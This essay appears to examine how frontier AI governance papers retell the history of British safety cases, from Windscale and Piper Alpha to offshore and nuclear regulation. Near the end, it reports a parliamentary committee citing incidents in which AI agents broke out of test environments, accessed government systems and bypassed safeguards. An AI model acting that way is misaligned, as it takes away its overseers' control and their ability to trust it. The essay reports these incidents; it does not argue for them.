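# How frontier AI governance writing retells the history of safety cases

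## What a safety case is and how British regulators use it

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. In Britain, the company that runs an offshore oil or gas platform must write one before production starts, and companies in nuclear power and air traffic control write them too. Since 2024, researchers, AI companies and government bodies have proposed safety cases for the most capable AI models, often citing British experience as a reason to expect good results. The usual account begins with Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform that burned in 1988. According to this account, Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, replaced fixed rules with safety cases, and offshore accidents then became less frequent.

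### An example: surviving a gas fire

Suppose the operator of a gas platform (the operator being the company that runs the site and bears the legal duty to keep it safe) wants to show that its crew could survive a large gas fire. Its argument might go like this, with invented figures:

- The claim is that everyone on board could shelter from the fire and then leave the platform alive.
- The reasons come down to minutes. People at the farthest workplace need 15 minutes to reach the temporary refuge, a protected space where the crew gathers in an emergency. The manager needs up to 30 to size up the fire and decide whether to evacuate, and boarding the lifeboats takes another 15. The refuge stays habitable for 90, which leaves half an hour to spare.
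- The evidence consists of timed drills, fire tests on the refuge's wall panels, and computer models of the heat and smoke from each kind of fire that the operator thinks possible.
- The argument holds only within limits: no more than 120 people aboard, the present layout, and ventilation dampers that shut when smoke arrives.

The refuge is a real legal requirement. *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* required operators to describe it in their safety cases, along with the routes to it and the means of evacuation. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator since 1975, at first set a limit on how often a refuge might fail. HSE's *Temporary refuges on offshore installations* (2022) explains that operators must now show that the refuge will protect its occupants for a specific length of time. This is why the argument in the example is stated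 in minutes.

A figure like the 90 minutes can depend on assumptions that don't always hold. The heat model in HSE's 2022 report treats the air inside the refuge as evenly mixed and the walls as evenly heated, and it is less accurate when a fire heats only one section of wall or when the refuge has many rooms. An operator who used that model for a whole accommodation block would have to include in the safety case both the figure and an explanation of why it still held.

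Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into the same four parts under slightly different names: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. They stress that the argument has to be about an outcome. A developer who lists the tests it ran, or the standard it followed, has not yet made a safety case. It still has to argue that those tests are enough, and the reader should presume the system unsafe until it does. (Some engineers draw the argument as a diagram, in a format such as Goal Structuring Notation, but a case can just as well be ordinary prose.)

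The gas fire would take up only one part of a real offshore safety case, which has to cover every hazard that could cause a major accident. The term "major accident" refers to events that can kill many people at once, such as a fire, explosion, toxic release or structural collapse, and excludes everyday workplace injuries.

### From submission to revision

A safety case regime is a legal system in which an operator must submit a safety case to a regulator, which assesses it and has powers to act on the result. The current law for Britain's offshore industry is *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*.

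The operator writes the case, which must demonstrate that the operator has identified all the major accident hazards, assessed the risks, and taken or planned suitable measures to control them. The case must also demonstrate that the operator's management, including its management of contractors, is adequate. Separately, the operator must arrange for an independent verifier to examine the equipment whose failure could cause or worsen a major accident. When it submits the case, the operator must declare that, having considered any reservations the verifier expressed, it finds its list of this equipment and its maintenance plan suitable.

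For a new production platform, the case must reach the regulator (HSE acting jointly with the Secretary of State) at least six months before operation begins. HSE's *Framework Diagram* (2021) divides those six months into 180 numbered days. During the first fortnight, an assessment manager reads the case and can send it back if it has little prospect of acceptance. Topic specialists then have until day 170 to examine their parts. If they are not satisfied, they raise formal issues, and the operator answers them. In the gas fire example, a specialist might ask why the operator trusted a simple heat model for a refuge with a dozen rooms, and the operator could respond with a better model, thicker insulation or a less generous figure. The last ten days are for a recommendation and a decision.

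The specialists use HSE's *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)*, issued in 2006, which describes a safety case as a "written demonstration of safety" and sets out 36 principles for judging one. Several concern the refuge. The operator should allow for injured people, darkness, smoke and damaged exits, and should consider what would happen if the ventilation failed to shut down. HSE also warns operators to be careful when they use numerical risk estimates to justify leaving out a safety measure. If engineering judgement or good practice favours including it, HSE wants a detailed explanation.

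A platform may not operate unless HSE has accepted its safety case. Refusals seem to have been rare, at least at the start. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*, HSE had accepted 225 cases for existing installations by the end of November 1995 and refused none, though it accepted many only after operators committed to major improvement programmes. It is unclear from the count alone whether HSE bargained hard or was reluctant to shut platforms already producing oil. HSE had planned to bargain. Barrell (1992), then head of its offshore safety division, wrote in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* that a transitional period would give his staff time to discuss the deficiencies of an unacceptable case and ask for a revised one.

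Once the regulator has accepted a safety case, the operator must follow the safety procedures it describes. Failing to do so is a criminal offence, subject to limited defences. In his 1996 lecture *The Development of Safety Legislation*, Cullen called this arrangement "self-regulation fenced with criminal sanctions", meaning that the operator works out its own rules and the courts can punish it for breaking them.

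The operator must also update the case as the platform changes, and the 2015 regulations require a thorough review at least every five years. A revision that materially changes the case takes effect only after the regulator has accepted it, and the operator must normally submit it three months ahead. If the operator in the example wanted to add beds for another forty workers, it would exceed one of the limits its argument depends on, and would have to recalculate how quickly people could reach the refuge and board the lifeboats. The regulator can also order a revision. If it does not accept the result, it can suspend the case, and the platform must then stop operating. Dismantling a fixed platform at the end of its life also requires an accepted revision.

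Other British regimes give the regulator a different role. Nuclear sites need a licence, which the regulator can take away. Onshore sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances submit a safety report, a close relative of the safety case. Under the 1984 rules, as Cullen described them, HSE could keep demanding improvements to the report but did not formally accept it. In air traffic control, *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Penny, Eaton and colleagues, 2001) reported that large organisations such as National Air Traffic Services approved their own safety cases, and the Civil Aviation Authority audited how they did so. Smaller organisations typically sent theirs to the Authority for approval. A proposal simply to "adopt safety cases" therefore leaves open who will judge them and what happens if one is rejected.

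### Fixed rules and goals

Prescriptive regulation specifies which equipment or procedures an operator must use. Goal-setting regulation (often called "goal-based") specifies the safety outcome and leaves the operator to choose and justify the means. In an example from Penny and colleagues, a prescriptive regulator would order the owner of a cliff to put a one-metre rail along the edge, while a goal-setting regulator would order the owner to prevent people from falling over it.

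An inspector can check a required rail with little more than a tape measure. If the regulation sets a goal instead, the owner might close the path or move it inland, but then has to persuade the inspector that the alternative works. A safety case is a formal way to do this, which is why safety cases and goal-setting so often appear together. But a regulator could set goals without ever asking for a written argument, or could demand a safety case from an operator who must also follow many detailed rules.

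Penny and colleagues, two of whom worked for the Civil Aviation Authority, favour setting goals over fixed rules. They argue that under fixed rules a company has done its duty once it has carried out the listed actions, so if an accident still happens, people blame whoever wrote the rules. Fixed rules also reflect the best engineering practice at the time they were written, so in a fast-changing industry they can stop companies from doing better. Cullen shared these worries but also saw advantages in specific rules. People can more easily tell what a specific rule requires of them, and inspectors can more easily detect breaches and treat different companies alike.

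Real regimes mix goals with detailed rules. Cullen recommended that the main offshore regulations set goals, but he expected that some detailed ones would still be needed. After Piper Alpha, operators had to install emergency shutdown valves on their platforms, a requirement that left little to their judgement. Regulations made in 1995, by contrast, told them to take "appropriate measures" to protect people from fire and explosion. The UK Government's *Goals-based and rules-based approaches to regulation* likewise finds that pure versions of either approach are rare in practice. A safety case regime also includes prescriptive rules. The operator may choose how to protect the crew from a gas fire, but it must appoint a verifier and review the case at fixed intervals.

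Most British safety goals apply only "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means an operator must adopt a safety measure unless it can show that the cost, time and trouble would be grossly disproportionate to the risk removed. In 2006, HSE regarded about £6 million per death averted as the lowest figure offshore operators should use when arguing that a measure cost too much.

### Frontier AI and the standard account

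Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models that match or exceed today's most capable ones. Several developers of these models had published safety frameworks, which are company-wide plans for handling dangerous capabilities. Developers became interested in safety cases from 2024 because a safety case offered a way to explain why a particular model was safe enough under such a plan. Buhl and colleagues argue that safety cases appeal to governments because they are flexible, letting a regulator ask a company to justify its own methods while the technology is moving too fast to settle on detailed rules.

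The British precedent, in the form that will be called the standard account, is that Piper Alpha led to the Cullen report, which replaced prescriptive rules with safety cases and made the industry safer. Applied to AI, it contains five claims:

1. Safety cases began in Britain's offshore oil industry. (Some versions name nuclear power instead.)
2. The Piper Alpha disaster, and Cullen's report on it, caused them to spread.
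3. They replaced prescriptive regulation.
4. They worked, in the sense that they made major accidents less likely.
5. The result carries over, so that a similar regime would make frontier AI safer.

An author can accept some of these claims without the others. Buhl and colleagues, for instance, trace the change to accidents across the 1960s to 1980s rather than to a single disaster. The claims also need different kinds of evidence. Historians can use archives to settle where the practice began, but judging whether it made platforms safer requires accident records. Neither source shows how far an AI model resembles an oil platform.

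The main events, in order:

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1957 | Reactor fire at Windscale, in north-west England |
| 1965 | Nuclear Installations Act |
| 1967 | Report on the sinking of the drilling rig Sea Gem |
| 1971 | Mineral Workings (Offshore Installations) Act |
| 1972 | Robens Committee's report on workplace safety law |
| 1974 | Explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant |
| 1974 | Health and Safety at Work etc. Act |
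| 1975 | HSE begins work |
| 1976 | Dioxin release at Seveso, Italy |
| 1982 | European "Seveso" Directive on industrial major accident hazards |
| 1984 | Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards Regulations |
| 1988 | Piper Alpha disaster |
| 1990 | Cullen's report on Piper Alpha |
| 1991 | HSE takes over offshore safety |
| 1992 | Offshore Safety Act |
| 1992 | Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations |
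| 1994 | Railways (Safety Case) Regulations |
| 1995 | Offshore regulations on fire, explosion and emergency response |
| 2005 | Revised Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations |
| 2006 | Crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan |
| 2009 | Charles Haddon-Cave's review of the Nimrod crash |

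## What frontier AI papers and companies say about the history

The full standard account rarely appears in the AI literature. Most AI authors who recommend safety cases give the history a sentence or less, usually to point out that other industries already use them. A group of safety engineers gives the longest version. They start with nuclear power, treat Piper Alpha as one accident among several, and concede that the method lacks robust evidence.

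Seven texts published between March 2024 and September 2026 show the range of this writing. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer might make into four kinds, beginning with the claim that its AI systems are incapable of causing a catastrophe. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with *Safety Cases*, proposes that developers be required to show a regulator that their risks fall below set limits. Buhl and colleagues wrote from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced its own research programme in a 2024 statement, *Safety cases at AISI*.

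Two of the later texts, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), come from the University of York, which has a large community of safety engineers. The most recent text is OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026).

The table covers the passage where each text introduces safety cases or, for Wasil and colleagues, the practice of other high-risk industries. The first column of answers combines the claims about origin and about Piper Alpha.

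| Text | Where and why safety cases began | Did they replace fixed rules? | Did they work? | Do they carry over to AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues | No origin; "used in six industries in the UK" | No claim | No claim | Assumed |
| Wasil and colleagues | No origin; examples from American nuclear regulation and the Challenger disaster | No claim | Other fields have "mature systems" | Yes; AI standards "should draw from best practices" |
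| Buhl and colleagues | "accidents in the 1960s-80s" | Yes; "an alternative approach" | "little empirical evidence" | Yes; a "future-proof tool" |
| AISI | No origin; definition from a defence standard | No claim | No claim | In part; AI has a "lack of established theory and practice" |
| Habli and colleagues | Nuclear power, "in response to the Windscale fire accident"; offshore after Piper Alpha | Yes; a shift "from compliance-based to goal-based approaches" | "a lack of robust evidence" | Yes; older safety practices "remain relevant" |
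| Feakins and colleagues | "for the nuclear industry in 1965" | Yes; flexible arguments "rather than prescriptive standards" | Other industries used them "successfully" | Yes, if AI developers adopt the actual methods |
| OpenAI | No origin; "used in other safety-critical industries" | No claim | Implies that aviation and nuclear cases are rigorous | An "aspirational north star" |

Habli and colleagues name Piper Alpha, Windscale and Nimrod, and cite Cullen's report. The other six introductions contain none of those four names. Most of these authors say too little about the North Sea to be fairly accused of getting its history wrong. A milder, fairer criticism is that an author who writes "used in six industries" gains credibility from a track record without describing it, so the reader can't tell whether the record is good.

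### Nuclear power in 1965, or three decades of accidents

According to Habli and colleagues, the British nuclear industry adopted the first safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. In their account, other industries followed after disasters of their own. Offshore oil and gas adopted them after Piper Alpha, which came 23 years after the first safety cases. The railways followed after the King's Cross escalator fire of 1987 and the Clapham train crash of 1988. The latest is high-rise housing, after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, which killed 72 people.

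The pairing of industries with disasters may be too neat. A disaster precedes each adoption, but the passage doesn't show what the disaster contributed. The Windscale fire happened eight years before 1965, and the railway safety case regulations date from 1994, six years after Clapham. Those gaps are long enough for other causes to have played a part. However, the passage appears under the heading "A Very Brief Overview of Safety Cases", so readers shouldn't expect an archival history.

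Feakins and colleagues also give 1965, but specify that this was when safety cases were first "formally" introduced. They leave out Windscale, though Ibrahim Habli, an author of both papers, knew about it. The second paper probably omits it because there was only one sentence for the history, and giving the date takes less space than explaining the cause. Every AI author who needs a line of background presumably faces the same constraint.

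Buhl and colleagues instead place the origin in energy, petrochemicals and transport, where companies had traditionally shown safety by following specific design rules for their products. After accidents in the 1960s to 1980s, critics argued that such rules gave companies little reason to assess the safety of their systems as a whole, and safety cases emerged as the alternative. That period includes Flixborough, Seveso and Piper Alpha, but not the earlier Windscale accident, which led to the first safety cases if the York authors are right about the nuclear industry.

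None of the seven texts introduces safety cases as having begun offshore. The AI literature therefore either doesn't address the first claim of the standard account or is already closer to the nuclear version.

### From rules to goals, and from goals to numbers

The third claim, that safety cases replaced prescriptive regulation, has more support. Buhl and colleagues make it, and so do both York papers. Habli and colleagues add as a reason that the people who build and run a system know best how to make it safe.

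These accounts omit the mix of goals and detailed rules that Cullen expected and Britain kept. A reader who learns only that Britain moved from rules to goals could easily conclude that a government must choose between them.

Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators turn safety cases into "hard standards" where appropriate, arguing that such standards are more objective and make companies more accountable. Feakins and colleagues object that this defeats the purpose of a flexible argument. The history seems to support Clymer and colleagues here, although they don't cite it, since Cullen also saw advantages in specific rules.

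The AI papers also use numerical limits on risk, which the standard account doesn't include. Clymer and colleagues define a safety case as an argument that the probability of a catastrophe over the period a system is in use is below an acceptable threshold, and they give 0.1% as an example. In the sample safety case in Buhl and colleagues, a risk is unacceptable if the chance of an event killing at least 1,000 people reaches one in ten million per year. Wasil and colleagues provide a table of illustrative limits. A developer would have to keep the risk from AI-enabled biological weapons below 1 in 100,000, for instance, and the risk of AI bringing about an unprecedented concentration of power below 1 in 1,000.

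The precedents for these numbers come mostly from outside British offshore practice. Wasil and colleagues cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which requires evidence that a reactor design's core would be damaged less than once in 10,000 years. They also cite the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body on whose scale for electronic safety systems a failure is "frequent" above a 1 in 1,000 chance per year and "incredible" below 1 in 10 million. Clymer and colleagues take a grid of likelihood and severity from the International Civil Aviation Organization. They model their six-step framework on Failure Modes and Effects Analysis, an engineering method for listing how parts can fail and the consequences.

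Borrowing from several places is fine, but a numerical threshold and the British test require different things of a company. A developer who has shown that its risk is below a fixed limit can stop there, whereas an offshore operator has to keep adding safety measures as long as they are reasonably practicable. An AI proposal that cites British safety cases and then sets a single threshold therefore uses the same kind of document but holds it to a different standard.

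Wasil and colleagues also show how a precedent can lose its detail. They write in their main text that American nuclear plants must keep the risk of deaths from reactor accidents below 0.1%. Taken literally, that would allow a plant to run a nearly one in a thousand chance of killing people. They clarify in a footnote that the limit is 0.1% of certain other risks to which the American population is exposed. Anyone who repeats the sentence without the footnote will misstate the limit.

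### What the cited works say about success

The argument for using safety cases in AI depends most on the claim that they have worked, but none of the seven introductions includes a claim that accidents became rarer. Buhl and colleagues are the most careful of the AI authors on this point. They report the criticism that safety cases give a false sense of assurance because adequate ones are very hard to write and hard to review. They also write that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases are effective, and that the nature of risk makes such evidence difficult to produce. (If an accident is unlikely in any one year, a regulator has to wait a long time to learn whether it has prevented one.) The only support they offer for the method is that practitioners mostly consider it effective and that Britain recognises it as good practice.

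These concessions appear in the body of the paper but not in its abstract or executive summary, which describe safety cases as common in aviation and nuclear power. To show why AI researchers took up the idea, Feakins and colleagues quote the introduction, which also omits the concessions. They then write that both Buhl and colleagues and Clymer and colleagues rely on the fact that safety-critical industries have used safety cases "successfully". Neither of the passages they quote contains that word or anything like it. Feakins and colleagues, critics who know the engineering literature well, added the claim of success in their retelling.

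Feakins and colleagues do set the reasoning out more exactly a few lines later. It runs roughly like this:

- Safety-critical industries have used safety cases.
- Those industries offer techniques that developers can apply to frontier AI.
- Therefore developers should use safety cases for frontier AI.

If the AI researchers don't borrow any of the techniques, they argue, the second step adds nothing and the rationale fails. That criticism is fair to Clymer and colleagues, whose introduction has one clause of justification. It is less fair to Buhl and colleagues, who give reasons that don't depend on precedent from other industries. For example, writing out an explicit argument could help a developer and its reviewers find the weak points in a risk assessment.

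Frontier AI papers leave out some of the doubts about safety cases found in the works they cite. For example, Clymer and colleagues cite Sujan and colleagues' 2016 review of safety case practice for the "six industries". Buhl and colleagues cite it, together with a 2007 paper by Inge and a 2012 report by the Health Foundation, a British health charity, for the statement that many industries use safety cases. But Habli and colleagues cite the same review for the point that organisations adopt safety cases on "face validity rather than conclusive evidence of their utility", meaning that the method looks sensible but nobody has properly tested it. Mark Sujan co-wrote the Habli paper, so this is presumably a fair reading of his own review.

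Researchers have also cited a 2017 study by Rinehart and colleagues for different points. Buhl and colleagues cite it as evidence that practitioners mostly think safety cases are effective, while Habli and colleagues list it among the works that point out how little robust evidence exists. Both can be right, because the study is a survey of opinion. Engineers who write safety cases may sincerely believe in them, and their belief is some evidence, but it can't replace a record of accidents.

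Some of the history comes from a critic, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Buhl and colleagues cite her 2011 paper both for their description of the older, rule-following industries and for the charge of false assurance. They cite a 2017 work by Tim Kelly to explain why people lost confidence in rules. Kelly had himself complained in 2008 about safety cases as "shelf-ware", documents that sit unread, and both York papers cite the complaint.

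Feakins and colleagues trace the citations in the other direction. Two prominent international documents, the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, define safety cases by citing Clymer and colleagues and Buhl and colleagues. An official who checks the references in either document will therefore reach the AI papers before any work on nuclear power or oil. If the official reads only Clymer and colleagues, the only evidence they will find for the precedent is one clause and one citation.

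The history of "risk cases" was lost in the retelling, and this had a practical effect. Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators review risk cases as well as safety cases, so that an AI system is in effect put on trial, with one side arguing that it is dangerous. The International AI Safety Report repeated the recommendation. As Feakins and colleagues point out, the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, and the Ministry of Defence, among others, considered the idea and rejected it. The AI proposals would only use risk cases alongside safety cases, and the ministry's decision doesn't show that they would fail in that role. But a government considering them would want to know why the ministry said no.

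### A definition from the Ministry of Defence

The clearest inheritance in these texts is the wording of a definition from military procurement. AISI takes its definition from the Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56, which describes a safety case as a structured argument that "provides a compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" for a system's safety. Feakins and colleagues use almost the same words, and Buhl and colleagues paraphrase a 2007 version. Habli and colleagues quote different wording from the same standard, in which the argument is only "intended to justify" that the system is acceptably safe.

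The second wording is more useful for learning from past accidents and judging whether safety cases work. Under it, a document can be a safety case and still be wrong, and the document's failures count as evidence against the method. Under the first wording, a bad argument isn't a safety case, because it is neither compelling nor valid. A defender of the method could then dismiss every disaster that happened under a poor safety case as a disaster without one.

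Habli and colleagues mention the loss of one of the ministry's own aircraft, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, over Afghanistan in 2006. The official review that followed highlighted the risk of safety cases degenerating into paperwork. The other three texts that use the ministry's definition introduce it without mentioning the crash.

At least one group of AI researchers seems to have misread the ministry's rules. Feakins and colleagues quote a paper by Bowen and colleagues, who argue that safety cases are insufficient for AI. Bowen and colleagues write that under the ministry's 1997 standards, "safety evaluations only need to confirm a single compelling safety case", after which "testing can stop". Feakins and colleagues call this a questionable interpretation and point to the ministry's guidance on managing equipment throughout its life. The offshore rules, which require reviews every five years,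 don't support it either. Feakins and colleagues also wonder whether the AI literature caused the mistake. A reader who knew safety cases only from papers about whether to release a model might well think that the work ended at release.

### What AISI, OpenAI and Parliament expect from other industries

The institutions have been more cautious than the standard account suggests. In its 2024 statement, AISI warned that frontier AI was a different kind of technology from those in industries that already used safety cases, and that its theory and practice were less settled. Researchers disagreed widely about how likely severe risks were and which safety methods worked. Anyone writing a complete safety case for a much more advanced model would have had to assume the results of experiments nobody had done. AISI therefore planned to write "sketches", partial arguments setting out the evidence a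 given safety method would need. It enlisted two AI companies and several research groups, including the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Buhl and colleagues worked.

Two years later OpenAI still described a full safety case as something to aim for. In its statement of 28 September 2026, the company proposes requiring structured safety documentation, ideally amounting to a safety case, before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward.) OpenAI acknowledges that it will be hard to make such cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power because of the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices, and how to investigate incidents in which a model has acted against its developer's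 intentions.

The proposals differ on when a safety case is needed. Clymer and colleagues focus on decisions to deploy a system, and Buhl and colleagues use deployment as their main example. According to Feakins and colleagues, Hilton and colleagues discussed a separate "pretraining safety case" in 2025. Feakins and colleagues somewhat disapprove, because they want one argument that covers a system's whole life. OpenAI would require the documentation before training can proceed. The nearest offshore equivalent is the rule that the regulator must accept a material revision to a safety case before it takes effect. A model in training changes constantly, so someone would have to decide how much change is material.

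The comparison with aviation and nuclear power leaves open who would approve an AI company's safety case. British nuclear sites need a regulator's licence, while large air traffic organisations approved their own safety cases. An AI company could therefore promise a safety case "as rigorous as aviation" and mean one that it had approved itself. In the passage where it makes the comparison, OpenAI calls for a requirement without saying who would impose it or judge the result.

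The latest call for regulation in Parliament doesn't lead with a precedent of this kind. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. Among the missing measures are independent verification of companies' safety claims, safety evidence before release, and any power to restrict or halt deployment. Offshore law already has equivalents of all three. It requires independent verification and a safety case submitted before production, and it lets the regulator suspend production.

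Yet the committee's summary draws no parallel with oil platforms or nuclear reactors. Its argument is based on recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. It adds that AISI is not a regulator, and that companies' voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee it access to new models before release. The committee seems to have arrived at most elements of a safety case regime without drawing on the Piper Alpha disaster.

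### Objections from an AI researcher and a York student

Some people who know the proposals well doubt that safety cases will transfer to AI, whatever their record elsewhere. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they damage how people form beliefs about risk, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a safety case is supposed to involve collecting evidence about risk from the start of development. They also recognise the complaint. Safety engineers have long worried about "paper safety", in which a company writes the argument at the end to justify what it has already decided to do. An AI author who had also reported the engineering literature's criticisms of safety cases would have been better prepared for Greenblatt's objection.

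Long (2026) raises a different difficulty in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. Austin Long, a doctoral student in York's safety assurance community, describes how safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system. If they draw it too tightly, they miss risks they are responsible for, and if they draw it too widely, they have to answer for things they can't control. They then specify the conditions in which the system will operate. They usually consider harm from its intended use and leave aside deliberate attacks.

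Long argues that anyone who tries this on a highly capable AI system immediately faces unsolved scientific problems. Researchers study these problems in agent foundations, a field that asks basic questions about how intelligence works. Long is unsure how to apply the engineers' methods to such a system, or whether they would work.

The AI papers give some support to this worry. An offshore operator can limit its argument to a fixed layout and a maximum number of people on board, but Buhl and colleagues expect that frontier models will often be released generally, to many users who do whatever they like with them. Habli and colleagues observe that safety cases for frontier AI concentrate on misuse by "bad actors", such as people who want help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. According to Long, safety engineers usually leave this kind of harm aside. A developer can still borrow the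 form of the argument, but would be applying it to the part of the problem where the older industries have the least experience.

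## Nuclear licensing after the Windscale fire of 1957

Habli and colleagues write that Britain's nuclear industry adopted the first safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire, but the link is looser. The 1965 Act restated a licensing system that Parliament had created in 1959. The fire probably hastened the creation of that system, but ministers said they wanted it for a new generation of civil power stations, and they exempted the organisation whose reactor had burned.

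### The fire and the inquiries

The two Windscale reactors, known as piles, made plutonium for Britain's first atomic bomb. The UK Atomic Energy Authority, a public body, ran them. Each pile was a huge stack of graphite with uranium fuel inside, cooled by air that then went up a chimney. The flow was two tons of hot air a second, according to a retrospective in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

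Radiation from the fuel left energy stored in the graphite, which staff periodically released by heating the pile, a procedure called a Wigner release. Pile No. 1 caught fire during one of these releases on 10 October 1957. According to Hansard (1957), the official record of Parliament, staff turned water on the fire at 8.55 the next morning and had the situation under control before noon. Radioactive iodine had escaped by then, which led to a ban on local milk sales.

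The Authority's chairman set up an inquiry under the physicist Sir William Penney. According to the abstract of its *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*, the committee sat for nine days, interviewed 37 people and examined 73 exhibits. The BBC's *Inquiry publishes cause of nuclear fire* summarises the causes it identified as human error, poor management and faulty instruments. The report went to the chairman, so the Authority, which operated the reactor, had both commissioned the inquiry and received its findings.

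On 8 November the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told the Commons that Sir Alexander Fleck would chair three further committees. Hansard (1957) has him describing their job as evaluating the technical data and putting right the deficiencies in the Authority's organisation. One MP asked for a completely independent committee of scientists. Macmillan answered that the real experts were all, in one way or another, employed under the Authority. (The Authority even holds the copyright in the standard history of the fire, Lorna Arnold's *Windscale 1957* (1992).)

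Macmillan also said that the accident had "no bearing on the safety of the nuclear power stations" then under construction. Windscale was a military installation, he said, and the civil stations worked too differently for this type of accident to happen in them. Another MP mentioned in the same exchange that Britain hoped to export its power stations, which gave Macmillan a commercial reason to stress the difference.

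### A law for the new power stations

Four months after the fire, the government announced that it would license and inspect nuclear reactors on land. Sir Ian Horobin, a junior minister, made the announcement in reply to a question about reactors run by bodies other than the Authority (Hansard, 1958). He added that the insurance market was ready to provide cover.

Much of what became the Nuclear Installations (Licensing and Insurance) Act 1959 dealt with insurance. When Lord Mills, the Minister of Power, introduced the bill in the Lords, he spent longer on compensation than on safety conditions. Under his scheme, a reactor's owner would have to compensate anyone its radioactivity harmed, whether or not the owner had been negligent, up to £5 million for each accident, and insure itself for that amount (Hansard, 1958). Mills thought the figure ample, since claims from Windscale had come to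 less than £100,000.

Lord Wilmot, replying for the opposition, thought the single limit arbitrary, because nobody could yet know how much damage a reactor might do and the same limit made little sense for both remote and crowded sites. He also objected to the ten-year deadline for claims, because some effects of radiation might take twenty years to appear. By the time the bill reached the Commons in February 1959, the deadline had become thirty years. Insurance would cover the first ten years, and Parliament would have to settle any claims after that.

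Reginald Maudling, who introduced the bill in the Commons, gave reasons for it that would have applied even without the fire. He told MPs (Hansard, 1959) that several civil stations were under construction and that a private company already had a research reactor. He also said it was uncertain what a private owner would owe the victims of an accident, and that the government's existing powers couldn't give "regular and definite assurance" that reactors met the highest standards. There was also a deadline, since Horobin had told the Commons in April 1958 that the new stations would receive their fuel in about two years and that Parliament would have settled the law well before then (Hansard, 1958).

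Some members doubted that the country needed the bill. Sir Frank Soskice pointed out that the Atomic Energy Act 1946 already let the government forbid anyone to build a nuclear plant or produce atomic energy without a licence. In the Lords, one peer asked whether the aim was "merely in order to provide an escape to private users" from the cost of accidents (Hansard 1958). This suspicion was too cynical, because the bill also created an inspectorate. But the limit on liability did help owners, since, as Maudling told the Commons, nobody could buy unlimited insurance against such a risk.

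Two articles in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International differ on how much the fire contributed to the Act. *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, a report of the inspectorate's anniversary conference, says that the fire led to the Act. *UKAEA's first 50 years* says that someone had already proposed an independent inspectorate and that the fire "hastened its formation". The second account fits the debates better, but the debates aren't neutral evidence, because a government that wanted to sell power stations would naturally present its bill as ordinary preparation for a new industry. Four months is also a short time to produce a policy, unless officials had already done some of the work, the fire had frightened them into hurrying, or both.

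Safety engineers tend to tell the story more simply. In his lecture slides *Introduction to Safety Cases*, Kelly (2011) lists Windscale, Piper Alpha and the Clapham rail crash as accidents that made industries reconsider how they managed safety. He places the last two in the 1990s, though both happened in 1988. He adds that safety standards at the time were often prescriptive codes.

British nuclear power in the 1950s gives little support to the standard account's third claim, that safety cases replaced fixed rules. The claim may be right for other industries, but nuclear power supposedly had safety cases first. Maudling told MPs that the government had laid down no code for safe construction or operation at the Authority's sites, and in April 1958 a code of practice for the new civil stations was still being written, so licensing filled a gap.

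*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) can be read as making the stronger claim that someone recommended safety cases after each of the Windscale, Flixborough and Piper Alpha accidents to prevent a repeat. Cullen did recommend them after Piper Alpha. Macmillan described Fleck's task as studying the data from the fire and reforming the Authority from within, and nothing in that description resembles a recommendation for safety cases.

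### The Authority's exemption

The 1959 Act did not apply to the Atomic Energy Authority, so the Authority would not have needed a licence to build a third pile at Windscale in 1960.

Mills defended this by arguing that the Authority's work was mainly experimental, so inspectors would need much closer daily contact with it than with an ordinary power station. They would also need to know as much about advanced research as the Authority's own scientists. This would require a far larger inspectorate or cause delays. He added that the Authority already had an absolute duty under a 1954 Act to prevent injury from its radioactivity, and that it was carrying out Fleck's recommendations. The prime minister would also direct it to follow the licensing department's codes of practice "so far as practicable". Maudling made the same case more briefly by asking who would guard the guards.

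Government departments were exempt too, on the ground that one department doesn't license another.

Reform therefore took two forms, which Horobin distinguished in a written answer of July 1958 (Hansard, 1958). The Authority was strengthening its own safety branch, as Fleck had advised, and the government was separately preparing the licensing bill. The changes to the safety branch were a direct response to the fire, so they are a better example of disaster leading to reform than the bill, although the branch regulated nobody outside the Authority.

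The new inspectorate also depended on the Authority for its knowledge. Mills expected that for years only the Authority would be able to do some of the safety work. Before the bill passed, the government chose Major-General S. W. Joslin, who had come from the Authority (Hansard, 1959), as the first chief inspector.

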